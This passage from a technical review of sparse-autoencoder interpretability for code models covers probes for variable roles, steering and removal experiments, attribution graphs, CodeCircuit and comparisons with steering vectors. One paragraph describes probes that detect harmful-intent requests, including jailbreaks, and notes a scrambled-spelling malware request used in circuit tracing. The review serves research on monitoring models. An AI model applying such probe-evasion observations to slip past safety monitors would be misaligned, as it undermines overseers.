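| SAE reconstruction | 0.857–0.881 | 74–78% |
| 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 72–75% |
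| One SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 62–71% |
| Characters of the code | 0.740, on a subset of the pairs | 75% |

The probes on activations respond to the change of role, but character counts alone get 75 percent, presumably because many edits leave a visible trace such as a missing `+=`. The evidence that the activations contain more than surface text rests on the probes' margin of 6 to 13 points over the character counts, but that margin appears in all five models.

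The SAEs lose most of this advantage. Probes on the reconstructions scored 4 to 12 points below probes on the original activations, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for every model. The reconstruction probes did only about as well as the character counts, and single features did worse. Some of the information that distinguishes the roles is therefore in the reconstruction error. It is not yet known whether SAEs trained on code would keep more of it.

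A probe can rank the two versions correctly and still label the edited variable with the role it has lost. Suppose a probe labels any variable that scores above 0.5 a gatherer. If the original scores 0.9 and the edited version 0.7, the probe labels both as gatherers. At thresholds fixed in advance, the probes labelled 68 to 71 percent of the edited variables as still having the role. The published accuracies imply that they labelled about 95 percent of the originals as having it.

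So the defining behaviour affects the score, but much of the score comes from things that the edit leaves in place, such as the loop, the starting value of zero or the surrounding calculation. The thresholds also cause some of the errors, because Vasson and colleagues set them on matched pairs, whose negatives differed from the positives more than the edited programs do. A threshold tuned on edited programs might do better. As they stand, these probes would be a poor way for a programmer to check whether a change had broken an accumulator.

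### What the best single features respond to

The features that Vasson and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B show why one feature is rarely enough to identify a role. For the most-wanted holder, the best feature in layer 17 has the Neuronpedia label "highest or lowest extremes". It is active on code that keeps a minimum, on calls to `max`, and in a sentence about finding the lowest fares. The best feature for gatherers has the label "initialization to zero". Gatherers usually start at zero, but many steppers do too.

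These features separate matched pairs well but fail on edited programs. The extremes feature had an AUROC of 0.848 on matched pairs and 0.474, slightly worse than guessing, on the edits. For one-way flags, which are true-or-false variables that change at most once, the AUROC of the best feature, labeled "boolean data types", fell from 0.949 to 0.354. A feature for Boolean values works well for distinguishing a flag from a list, but not for detecting an edit that lets the flag change back, because the edited variable is still Boolean.

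In layer 9, one feature, labelled "assignment with value", was the best predictor of two roles. Higher activation predicted a most-recent holder, and lower activation predicted a follower, a variable that takes the old value of another variable. The search had to return some feature for each role, so the fact that it selected a feature is no evidence that the feature represents that role.

### Names, positions and languages

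Renaming the variable hardly changed the probes' ranking scores, but it did change individual decisions for 10.8 percent of the variables with the role and 12.4 percent of those without it, so the name still mattered in borderline cases. Vasson and colleagues renamed only the variable in question, and the surrounding names can still reveal its role. For example, `total` may become a neutral name while the next line still says `average = ... / count`. The control therefore rules out dependence on that one name, but not on names in general.

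Vasson and colleagues inserted another mention of the variable after the statement, for example `print(total)`, and read the activation there because the variable's own name comes too early in the line. The added mention might lead the model to compute something it would not otherwise have computed, but the effect seems modest. At one layer of each model, probes scored the original above the edited version in 86 to 92 percent of pairs at the inserted mention, compared with 79 to 92 percent at the end of the statement.

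Differences between languages were larger. For steppers, the probes' AUROC was 0.972 in Python and 0.682 in JavaScript. At a fixed threshold, single features detected 90 percent of the steppers in `for` loops but 62 percent of those updated in other ways. Some of this gap may reflect the mix of languages, but the share also fell within Python, from 90 to 75 percent, on small samples.

Vasson and colleagues also asked twelve models to identify the roles directly. Each prompt gave the definition of a role, the code and up to eight worked examples, and the model had to answer yes or no. Gemma 3 27B did best, with 72 percent of its answers correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gemma 3 12B got about 66 percent right. These were base models without training as assistants, so the question format may have held them back. Still, the results suggest that a model may be unable to apply a role's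 definition when asked, even if the role can be decoded from its activations.

### Removing a role while the model writes

In the generation experiments, Vasson and colleagues gave the three Gemma models MBPP tasks. They tested 31 feature-model pairs across five roles and compared each with ten random SAE features from the same layer.

To remove a role, the researchers used weight orthogonalization on tasks where both the reference solution and the model's normal solution contained that role. They then ran the labelling rules on the program the modified model wrote.

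| Model | Cases | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and the program passed its tests | Advantage over random features in the passing cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91 | 41 | 2 | 1.3 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 109 | 72 | 4 | 1.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 187 | 131 | 15 | 3.7 points |

The third column shows that the role disappeared in 45 to 70 percent of cases, but this alone doesn't show that removal succeeded. Anything that breaks the program also removes the role, since even an empty output contains no gatherer. In Gemma 2 2B, the feature for most-wanted holders eliminated the role in every eligible case, but so did at least one of the random features. The gatherer feature eliminated the role more often than its random controls did, but the share of tasks solved fell by 33 points.

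After a convincing removal, the program would still solve the task, but by other means, such as calling `sum(values)` instead of using a loop that adds to `total`. Such results were rare. The advantages in the last column are small, and all three confidence intervals include zero.

### Adding a role

Vasson and colleagues also used steering to try to add a role, on tasks where the reference solution contained the role but the model's own solution did not. They chose the steering strength on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. In Gemma 2 2B, the five features shown in detail produced the missing role in 10 to 19 percent of cases. When only programs that passed their tests were counted, steering beat random features by 0.9 to 1.9 points across the three models, and again every interval included zero.

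Steering did have partial effects. Among outputs that were valid code, the stepper features raised the share of programs that called `range` by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B and 9 points in Gemma 3 4B. Counting loops in Python usually start with a call to `range`, so steering produced the syntax associated with steppers more reliably than it produced complete steppers. The gatherer features raised the use of operators like `+=` by only about 2 points.

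A smaller experiment allowed only steering strengths that caused no loss of correct programs on twelve calibration tasks. It compared SAE features with probe directions at equal strength, for four roles in three models. The best permitted strength was zero in ten of the eleven role and model combinations that could be evaluated. The exception was the most-wanted holder in Gemma 2 2B. Of the five eligible test tasks, four showed the role with the SAE direction and three with the probe direction, compared with one for a random direction and none for a random SAE feature. These results are consistent with directions specific to the role, but five tasks are too few to establish that. Only one of the resulting programs passed its tests for each of the SAE, probe and random directions.

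### One repaired program, line by line

In the most striking example, Gemma 3 4B had to write code to find the most frequent item in a list. It normally wrote a stub, `return 0`, which failed all three tests. With a most-wanted-holder feature added, it wrote a working search. The paper prints the search's three central lines, which are marked below. The other lines show one possible way to complete the function.

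```python
def most_frequent(items):
    max_count = 0
    max_item = None
    for item in items:
        count = items.count(item)
        if count > max_count:      # printed in the paper
            max_count = count      # printed in the paper
            max_item = item        # printed in the paper
    return max_item
```

For the first item in the list `[2, 3, 3]`, `count` is 1. The highest count so far, `max_count`, is 0, so the comparison `count > max_count` is true and the line `max_count = count` sets `max_count` to 1. The variable `max_count` is a most-wanted holder because the code compares each new count with it and replaces it only if the new count is higher. The next line sets `max_item` to 2, the item being counted. `max_item` is never compared with anything, but it qualifies as a companion under the labelling rules because it changes only when `max_count` does.

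For the first 3, `count` is 2, which is greater than 1, so `max_count` becomes 2 and `max_item` becomes 3. For the second 3, `count` is again 2, which is not greater than `max_count`, so nothing changes and the function returns 3.

This repair does not establish that the feature supplied the missing idea of a running maximum. The model had written no search at all, and almost any real attempt at this task contains a most-wanted holder, so a disturbance that merely stopped the model from returning a stub could have had the same result. Vasson and colleagues make this point, and two of their other repairs support it. Steering repaired programs for the volume of a cuboid and for a product divided by the length of a list, but the targeted role did not appear in either. Repairs were also rare, with eight in 292 combinations of feature and task. Vasson and colleagues chose this example for display,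 and six cases drawn at random all failed their tests.

In one failure, steering produced the intended role but broke the program. Gemma 2 2B had correctly checked whether a piece of text occurred inside any string in a list, using `if substring in list_of_strings[i]`. Steering towards the walker role, in which a variable moves through the elements of a data structure, changed the condition to `if i == substring`. The variable `i` now stood for an element instead of a position, but the program looked for an exact match and passed one test out of three instead of all three.

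### What the null result leaves open

The failure to beat random features on working programs could mean that the models don't rely on these directions, or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect. In Gemma 3 12B, the role disappeared and the program passed in 8 percent of cases, against about 4 percent for the random features. The 187 cases came from only 63 different tasks. If those tasks are the effective sample, the standard error of the 8 percent is about 3.4 points, so a real doubling would be hard to tell from chance. The smaller models provided even less data, since Gemma 3 4B solved only 14 of the 121 tasks before any intervention.

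The choice of features may also have made the interventions less effective. The study selected features associated with a role, but *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that features which match a concept in the input tend to steer poorly, while those whose effect on the output matches their promoted tokens steer well. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that taking the features with the top statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and suggests adding related features into which the SAE may have split the concept. That advice fits the reading results, where 64 features contained much more information about a role than one did, but Vasson and colleagues changed only one feature at a time in the interventions.

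The strength of the interventions is uncertain too. For most features in the two smaller models, the scale used for steering didn't match the feature's recorded maximum, and the researchers could not establish where the values came from. Removal edited every layer and affected how the model processed the prompt, so a milder edit at one layer might have done less damage.

None of this makes these features usable controls. Steering with them would do a programmer more harm than good, and she could not have predicted that from a high probe score. It is still unclear whether the models use roles when they write code. Tasks with two natural solutions, one with the role and one without, would test this more cleanly. For example, a model asked to add up a list can write a loop with a gatherer or call `sum`. If removing the gatherer direction made it switch to `sum` and still pass the tests, and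 removing random directions did not, damage to the model could no longer explain the result.

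## Tracing how features lead to a line of code

When Vasson and colleagues removed a role feature and the program broke, they could not see which later steps had gone wrong. An SAE describes the activation at one layer, but doesn't show how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. To explain why a model writes ` best` after `if v >`, researchers also need to know how features influence one another. They use the term "circuit" for a set of connected features that produces a particular behaviour.

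In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from SAE features because the attention heads and neurons in earlier circuits were hard to interpret. When they ablated the features that a person judged irrelevant to a classifier's task, the classifier generalised better to new data.

### From SAEs to transcoders

The MLPs are the main obstacle to tracing influence between SAE features. For example, a neuron might add the strengths of two features, subtract 1, and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If both features have strength 1, the neuron outputs 1, and removing the first feature lowers the output to 0. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the output is already 0, so removing that feature changes nothing. An influence that a researcher measures on one program may therefore be absent in another.

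Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They studied a substitute for the MLP called a transcoder. An SAE receives an activation and rebuilds the same activation. A transcoder receives the activation *x* that enters an MLP and predicts what the MLP will output:

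*loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)*

The transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like those of an SAE, but its features describe what the MLP does, and a researcher can run the model with the transcoder in the MLP's place. A feature in one transcoder then contributes to a feature in a later one, at the same token, by

*contribution = strength of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder row)*

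The strength depends on the program, but the dot product is the same for every input, so it describes a lasting connection between the two features.

Transcoder features don't seem harder to understand than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. Sixteen of those 38 SAE features seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with six of the 41 transcoder features.

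In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained two SAEs at once, one on an MLP's input and one on its output. An extra penalty encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features. The connections between features became much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the sparse connections reflect something the model learned. So far the method covers one MLP at a time.

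### Building an attribution graph

Dunefsky and colleagues traced important contributions backwards from a chosen feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended this to whole models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. Building an attribution graph for one prediction takes five steps.

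1. Run the model on the prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each token. These features, the input tokens and the likeliest next tokens are the nodes of the graph.
2. Add error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. With these errors added back, and with the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their recorded values, the substitute gives exactly the model's output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds only for the given input, because the errors are specific to it.
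3. Calculate the influence of each node on every later node. This is the node's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and the weight includes routes through attention from one token to another.
4. Prune the nodes and connections that contribute little to the predicted token.
5. Change some of the remaining features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

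The following graph is a made-up example for the function `scan`. The text ends with `if v >`, and the model predicts ` best`. The graph leaves out constants and thresholds.

| From | To | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts at an element", active after `best = values[0]` | "Running maximum", at `>` | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| "Compares an item", at `>` | "Running maximum", at `>` | 5 × 0.6 = 3 |
| Error nodes | "Running maximum", at `>` | 1 |
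| "Running maximum", at `>` | Output ` best` | 6 × 0.5 = 3 |
| "Compares an item", at `>` | Output ` best` | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
| The earlier token ` best` | Output ` best` | 1.5 |
| Error nodes | Output ` best` | 1 |

The influences on "running maximum" add up to its strength of 6, and those on the output add up to a score of 6. To decide what to prune, the researcher converts each influence to a share of its target's total. "Compares an item" provides 8 percent of the output's score directly. It also provides half of "running maximum", which provides half of the score, so this route adds 25 percent and brings its total share to 33 percent. The same calculation gives 17 percent for "starts at an element", 25 percent for the earlier token and 25 percent for the error nodes.

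According to the graph, ablating "compares an item" should lower "running maximum" from 6 to 3 and the score of ` best` from 6 to 4. If the score barely moves when the researcher does this in the original model, the graph is wrong about this connection.

Real graphs are far larger and can have millions of connections even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt to 236 nodes with a light setting and to 55 with their default setting. The score for how much of the nodes' input the graph accounts for fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

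The researchers' clearest example of a computation is arithmetic. To solve 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the approximate size of the sum and its last digit along separate paths. When the researchers set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their original strength, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, as the graph implied. The exact digit is harder to explain. An 8 would fit 9 + 9, but the same experiment on the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

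### CodeCircuit

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) used attribution graphs to predict whether a line of generated code is correct. It adapted a method for checking written reasoning from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B wrote solutions to MBPP tasks in Python and to translated versions in Java and C++. The researchers built one graph for each line, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

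They then reduced each graph to a fixed list of statistics. Some measure the graph's size, such as the number of active features and how many remain in each layer after pruning. Others measure its shape, including the density of connections, the number of disconnected pieces and the length of the shortest route from input to output. The list also includes the influence of the error nodes, the average feature strength, and two measures of the model's confidence in the next token. They trained a classifier made of decision trees on labelled lines to predict correctness from these statistics.

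The table gives AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The baselines include several measures of output confidence and three scores based on how the model's activations develop.

| Language | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | CodeCircuit trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57–0.59 |

The graphs contain information about correctness that output confidence lacks. The classifier also takes confidence as an input, but confidence alone was almost useless in Python, so it can't explain the result there. However, CodeCircuit was trained on labelled lines, while the baselines are ready-made scores. A fairer comparison would include a probe trained on the original activations with the same labels.

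The labels are another problem. They came from GPT-4o rather than from running the programs, and GPT-4o was told to mark as wrong any line that violates the task and every line after it. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, whatever they contain. Suppose every program has ten lines, a third of programs contain an error, and the first error is equally likely on any line. Then 18 percent of lines are labeled wrong, as in the Python data, and ranking lines by line number alone gives an AUROC of 0.68. The classifier could partly infer the line number, because a graph for a later line covers more tokens and so tends to have more active features.

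This could also help explain why the AUROC rose from about 0.80 to 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute the rise to richer internal activity in harder tasks. A classifier given only the line number and the length of the preceding text would show how much of the result depends on position.

Even if the Python score is taken at face value, it is too low for CodeCircuit to be a practical way to detect wrong lines. When set to catch 95 percent of the wrong lines, it also flags 78 percent of the right ones. If 18 percent of all lines are wrong, only about 22 percent of the flagged lines are wrong.

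He and colleagues describe the transfer between languages as robust, but they compare it only with the probability of the most likely token. A classifier trained on Java scored only 0.55 on Python, compared with 0.80 for one trained on Python. The classifier trained on Python scored below the best baseline on C++. These results give little support to their claim that errors have a universal signature across programming languages.

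CodeCircuit's classifier receives counts, strengths and distances, but not which features are active, so it doesn't identify programming concepts. If a feature for running sums and a feature for semicolons swapped names, every statistic would stay the same. A wrong line could produce an unusual graph because the model failed to track a variable, or because the code is long or unfamiliar.

He and colleagues show only one causal test in detail, and it involves a named feature. When asked for a binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list, the model wrote `high = mid` where the code needed `high = mid - 1`. With the list `[5]` and the target 3, `low`, `high` and `mid` are all 0, and the faulty line leaves them there, so the loop never ends. The researchers traced the mistake to a feature they interpreted as "greedy matching". When they set the feature to zero, the model wrote the correct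 line.

This repair shows that the feature affected one decision in one program. The two versions differ only in whether ` - 1` follows `mid`, and if the model gave them similar probabilities, many small disturbances could have changed its output. In Tahimic and Cheng's experiment, even removing a control direction repaired some programs. The repair also doesn't test the graph statistics, since it changed a single feature rather than the density or size of a graph. He et al. mention other repairs from strengthening features related to variable binding, but they report no success rate or comparison with random features.

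### Groups of features that are active together

Vasson and colleagues changed only one feature at a time, although the information about a role was spread over many. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026) describes a way to find and change groups of features. The method uses ordinary SAEs and needs only a handful of prompts.

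Researchers ran prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three worked examples, through Gemma 2 2B and kept the five strongest features at each token in every layer. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. After they dropped features active on more than 1 percent of ordinary text, the remaining connections formed separate groups. They ablated each group to see which ones affected the answer, and chose the groups for concepts such as "China" and relations such as "capital city" partly by hand.

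To steer the model, the researchers ablated one group of features and strengthened another. For example, replacing the "China" group with the "Nigeria" group should change the answer from Beijing to Abuja. The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer.

| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
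| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, steering with only the most influential feature for each concept or relation succeeded in 83, 83 and 75 percent of cases, less often than steering with groups of features. General damage to the model can't explain the groups' success, because a random disturbance would rarely produce the name of the right capital.

The groups for verbs were less successful and less specific. Ablating them lowered accuracy on country facts from 100 to 73 percent. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads, rather than such groups, may handle relations such as antonyms and past tenses. Feature groups may also not fully capture programming concepts such as returning to the variable that holds a maximum, because the result of that operation depends on the context too.

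Deng and colleagues did not test the method on code. A correlation within a short prompt is weak evidence of a connection, because two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of 1. In `scan`, the method could group a feature for the word "best" with one for running maxima. For countries and translations, Deng and colleagues kept only the features that recurred across prompts. Doing the same with programs that keep a maximum under different names would help exclude the feature for the word. Researchers could then repeat the role-removal experiment with the whole group and with random groups of the same size.

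### How closely a graph matches the model

Grouping features that are active together doesn't show how one causes another. An attribution graph describes causal links, but in a substitute model built with transcoders, which may compute the same output in a different way from the original model. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests on a small model, the substitute with the largest cross-layer transcoder and no error corrections had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The corrections make the two models' outputs match on the original prompt, but they don't guarantee that both models will respond the same way to a change.

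Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the substitute and in the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers, so a short connection in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain. Their tests of individual circuits were also lenient, since they usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

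Error nodes also limit the explanation, because they influence other nodes but have no inputs and no meaning a person can read. In one example graph, error nodes accounted for 39 percent of the influence on the output with cross-layer transcoders, and 63 percent with a separate transcoder for each layer, the kind that CodeCircuit uses. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Code that looks unlike the transcoder's training text could cause the same problem.

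Larger transcoders reduce the errors, with diminishing returns. Arora and colleagues instead use the model's own neurons, which leaves the model's forward computation intact and so needs no error nodes. *ADAG* (2026) builds on their method, then groups the neurons and describes each group automatically. Ameisen and colleagues had to group features by hand because no automatic method they tried was good enough. But they also found that neurons were less interpretable than transcoder features.

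The fixed attention patterns may matter most for code. The invented graph above has a "running maximum" feature that promotes ` best`, but a feature with a fixed direction can't also promote ` x1` when a programmer uses that name. A model that handles both names probably attends from `>` back to the variable that keeps the maximum and copies its name. The graph would then show a strong connection from the earlier token ` best` to the output. It would not show how the variable's role led the model to attend to ` best` rather than ` total`. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same failure in ordinary text, where a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" and the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier.

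OpenMOSS has extended the method to address this. Its graphs include interpretable attention nodes and show which pairs of features cause one token to attend to another. Neuronpedia now lets users generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. A graph for `scan` could show whether attention to ` best` depends on a feature for the variable's role or only on one for its name.

Finally, each graph covers a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A circuit from one program may therefore use features that are inactive in another, even if the model does the same thing in both.

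The fixed dot products between transcoder features are more general, but many have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. Restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit additions removed much of this interference, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Doing the same for programs that keep a running maximum, with varied names and layouts, would show which connections recur. CodeCircuit compared thousands of graphs, but only by their overall statistics, so it could not show whether the same features play the same role in different programs.

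## Comparison with probes, steering vectors and newer tools

Training SAEs for a new model takes a lot of compute, while a probe for one concept needs only some labelled examples. Vasson and colleagues' probes also recognised variable roles more accurately than single SAE features did. SAEs are therefore worth training only if they offer something that methods needing less compute don't.

The cheapest of these is the difference of means. A researcher collects activations from examples with a concept and examples without it, averages each group, and subtracts:

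*v = average activation with the concept − average activation without it*

Researchers can use *v* for both detection and steering, but it includes anything that differs on average between the two groups of programs. Suppose two programs with a running sum give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two without one give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so *v* is their difference, (3, −1). The 3 may come from the running sum, while the −1 may only reflect longer variable names in the second pair.

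### The tests that went against SAEs

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, finetuning, probes, differences of means and several other methods, using two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts per layer from the labels of Gemma Scope features, and a language model wrote texts containing each concept. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept, half of which contained it.

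The detection test also included texts that use a related word in another sense. For the concept of program loops, this could be a text about a loop of string. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A judge rated how well each answer included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Wu and colleagues combined these ratings into a single score, which Wang, Hu and colleagues also used.

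Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by finetuning. A new method that learns a single direction from labelled examples was competitive with both. Difference of means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs did worse than difference of means and the new method at both steering and detection.

The design puts SAEs at a disadvantage if the labels are inaccurate. Suppose a feature is labeled "code errors" but mostly responds to `try` blocks. A difference of means is computed from texts about code errors, so it captures the concept in the label, while the feature doesn't and scores badly. AxBench therefore tests features and their labels together. This is a fair test for someone who picks features by label, but it is less informative about what the dictionary contains.

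*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and colleagues, avoids this problem by training classifiers on the features without using the features' labels. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, the study compared these classifiers with ones trained on the original activations. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and repeated the comparison with few examples, with unbalanced classes and with some mislabelled examples. The classifiers trained on SAE features did not do better overall in any of these settings.

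*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that combining SAE classifiers with the baselines brought no consistent gain over combining the baselines alone, even though SAEs won on some individual datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that early results repeatedly looked promising for SAEs, but the advantage disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

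An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. Researchers hoped the features would present the activation's information in a more useful form. A probe with access to thousands of numbers can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, while one restricted to a few meaningful features might pick up fewer and so work better on unfamiliar data.

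Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that use jailbreaks, which are tricks to get around a model's restrictions. The SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, and the team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

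The SAE probes had one success, revealing misleading patterns in the training data. The team removed these patterns before training the ordinary probes, which made the comparison slightly harder for the SAE probes. The researchers thought they could probably have found the patterns without SAEs, given more time.

Sam Marks, who led the work on *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed with the team's interpretation. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe on new data, because classifiers that depend on only a few concepts don't necessarily generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a clear gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. The model might not have a single concept of harmful intent, or the SAE might have missed it.

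The second possibility is plausible in general. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, although they explained about 71 percent of the variance.

One of the few results in favour of SAEs comes from code. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), cited by Wu and colleagues, used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. No other method they compared suppressed these expressions more effectively without doing more harm elsewhere. Smith and colleagues consider such successes niche, because an SAE can easily capture a concept as simple as "this is a regular expression". Many programming concepts have an equally distinctive form, but a running maximum does not, because programmers can write it in many ways.

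### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that these tests measured the wrong thing. In all of them, researchers first named a concept, then tried to detect or add it. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are most useful when researchers have a question but can't name the concept that answers it. The concept may turn out to be a familiar one. For example, a researcher might ask what makes people click on news headlines, and learn from a list of features that surprise is part of the answer.

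On this view, a probe suits a concept like "running sum", because researchers can label examples of it. An SAE is better suited to finding out why a model fails at, say, 300 particular tasks, because it can supply thousands of candidate explanations, which researchers can rank by how often they occur in the failures. The search by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues that found the "toxic persona" feature fits this pattern, because they had no labelled examples of such a persona when they began.

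The distinction explains most of the results, but it doesn't show that SAEs are the best tool for discovery. A researcher could also find possible concepts by giving the failed programs to a language model and asking what they have in common. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simple baselines matched SAEs at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, both of which are discovery tasks. Marks mentions that searching the training data by meaning was a strong alternative to SAEs in an auditing game, an exercise in which researchers had to find out what was wrong with a model.

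Marks thinks SAEs are more useful in a third situation, where researchers know the concept but can't collect examples that isolate it. Suppose every buggy function in a dataset comes from one company and every correct function from another. A probe trained on these data may learn the companies' naming styles. If no other data exist, a researcher can't train a second probe to separate style from bugs. With an SAE, she could look at the features the probe relies on and delete those for naming style. Marks, Rager and colleagues improved their classifier this way in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

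He concedes that the original demonstration is now less convincing. Its classifier predicted people's professions and had learned to rely on gender, but deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the situation would arise often, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting better data. This objection is fairly strong for code because programs are easy to edit. For example, the researcher could rename the variables in both companies' functions and train the probe again.

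### What changed in the 2026 steering test

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) wrote the most direct reply to AxBench, *Steering LLMs?*, and claim in its subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. They used AxBench's instructions and scoring with Gemma 2 9B, but changed how they chose the features, labels and steering strengths.

Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from the topic tags, such as "baseball", that Stack Exchange users give their own posts. For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active, and predicted a tag if the share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for features whose predictions matched a tag, heavily penalizing activity on posts without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with little effect on the output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

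They also chose a separate strength for each feature from 20 values, using repeated splits of 20 instructions. AxBench had used ten instructions, five for choosing the strength and five for testing it.

With these changes, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA, a finetuning method that trains small additions to a model's weights. Prompting still did better, so the subtitle overstates the results. The LoRA score also came from the original AxBench study, which used its own concepts. Prompting scored higher with the new labels, possibly because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than a long automatic description. LoRA might have scored higher too if Jørgensen and Hansen had run it on the same labels.

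Part of the gain came from choosing better features, since the selected features steered better than random features even with their old Neuronpedia labels. The filter for effect on the output and the sparsity of the SAE each made only a modest difference.

The two studies are therefore compatible. AxBench measured how well a typical labelled feature steers, while Jørgensen and Hansen measured the features that best matched a common topic. Someone who needs a running-sum feature can't switch to a concept the dictionary represents better, so she should expect results closer to AxBench's. Jørgensen and Hansen's work still gives her good reason to select features with labelled data and tune each one separately.

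Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, started from given behaviours. One was to make the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B answer in JSON, a text format for structured data, without being asked. Adding a difference-of-means vector worked on 97.6 percent of prompts, while adding the best SAE feature worked on 43.9 percent. Two other features with JSON-related labels worked on 25.6 and 0 percent. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt worked on 67.1 percent.

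With the best-performing vector, every answer began with "fastjson", the name of a software library. This side effect couldn't have been predicted from the vector's formula. Putting the word in the prompt worked less well than using the vector, so the word alone doesn't explain the vector's effect.

On another task, writing only in lowercase, the difference of means scored 95.6 percent and the best feature 92.2 percent, compared with 80 percent for an explicit instruction. The labels of the features that worked had no obvious connection with lowercase text. Xie also reports that SAE features did better on mathematical reasoning, using a steering strength that fell to almost nothing within about nine tokens. He compares the effect to adding a guiding word to the prompt.

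### Security vectors

Several studies have looked for programming concepts without SAEs, most often security. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) built a difference-of-means vector from pairs of programs, one with a vulnerability and one with it fixed. Each prompt contained both versions, marked (A) and (B), followed by one of the two letters as the answer. They subtracted the activation at the insecure answer from that at the secure one. They varied which letter marked the secure version so that the effect of the letters themselves would cancel out. About 50 pairs were enough for a stable vector.

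Vectors from Python, C++ and Java programs were similar, with cosine similarities between 0.58 and 0.95 depending on the model and languages. The researchers then added the Python vector while six models completed 91 programs in Python and C or C++. The table shows the percentage of completions that passed both the functional tests and the security checks.

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
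|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 |
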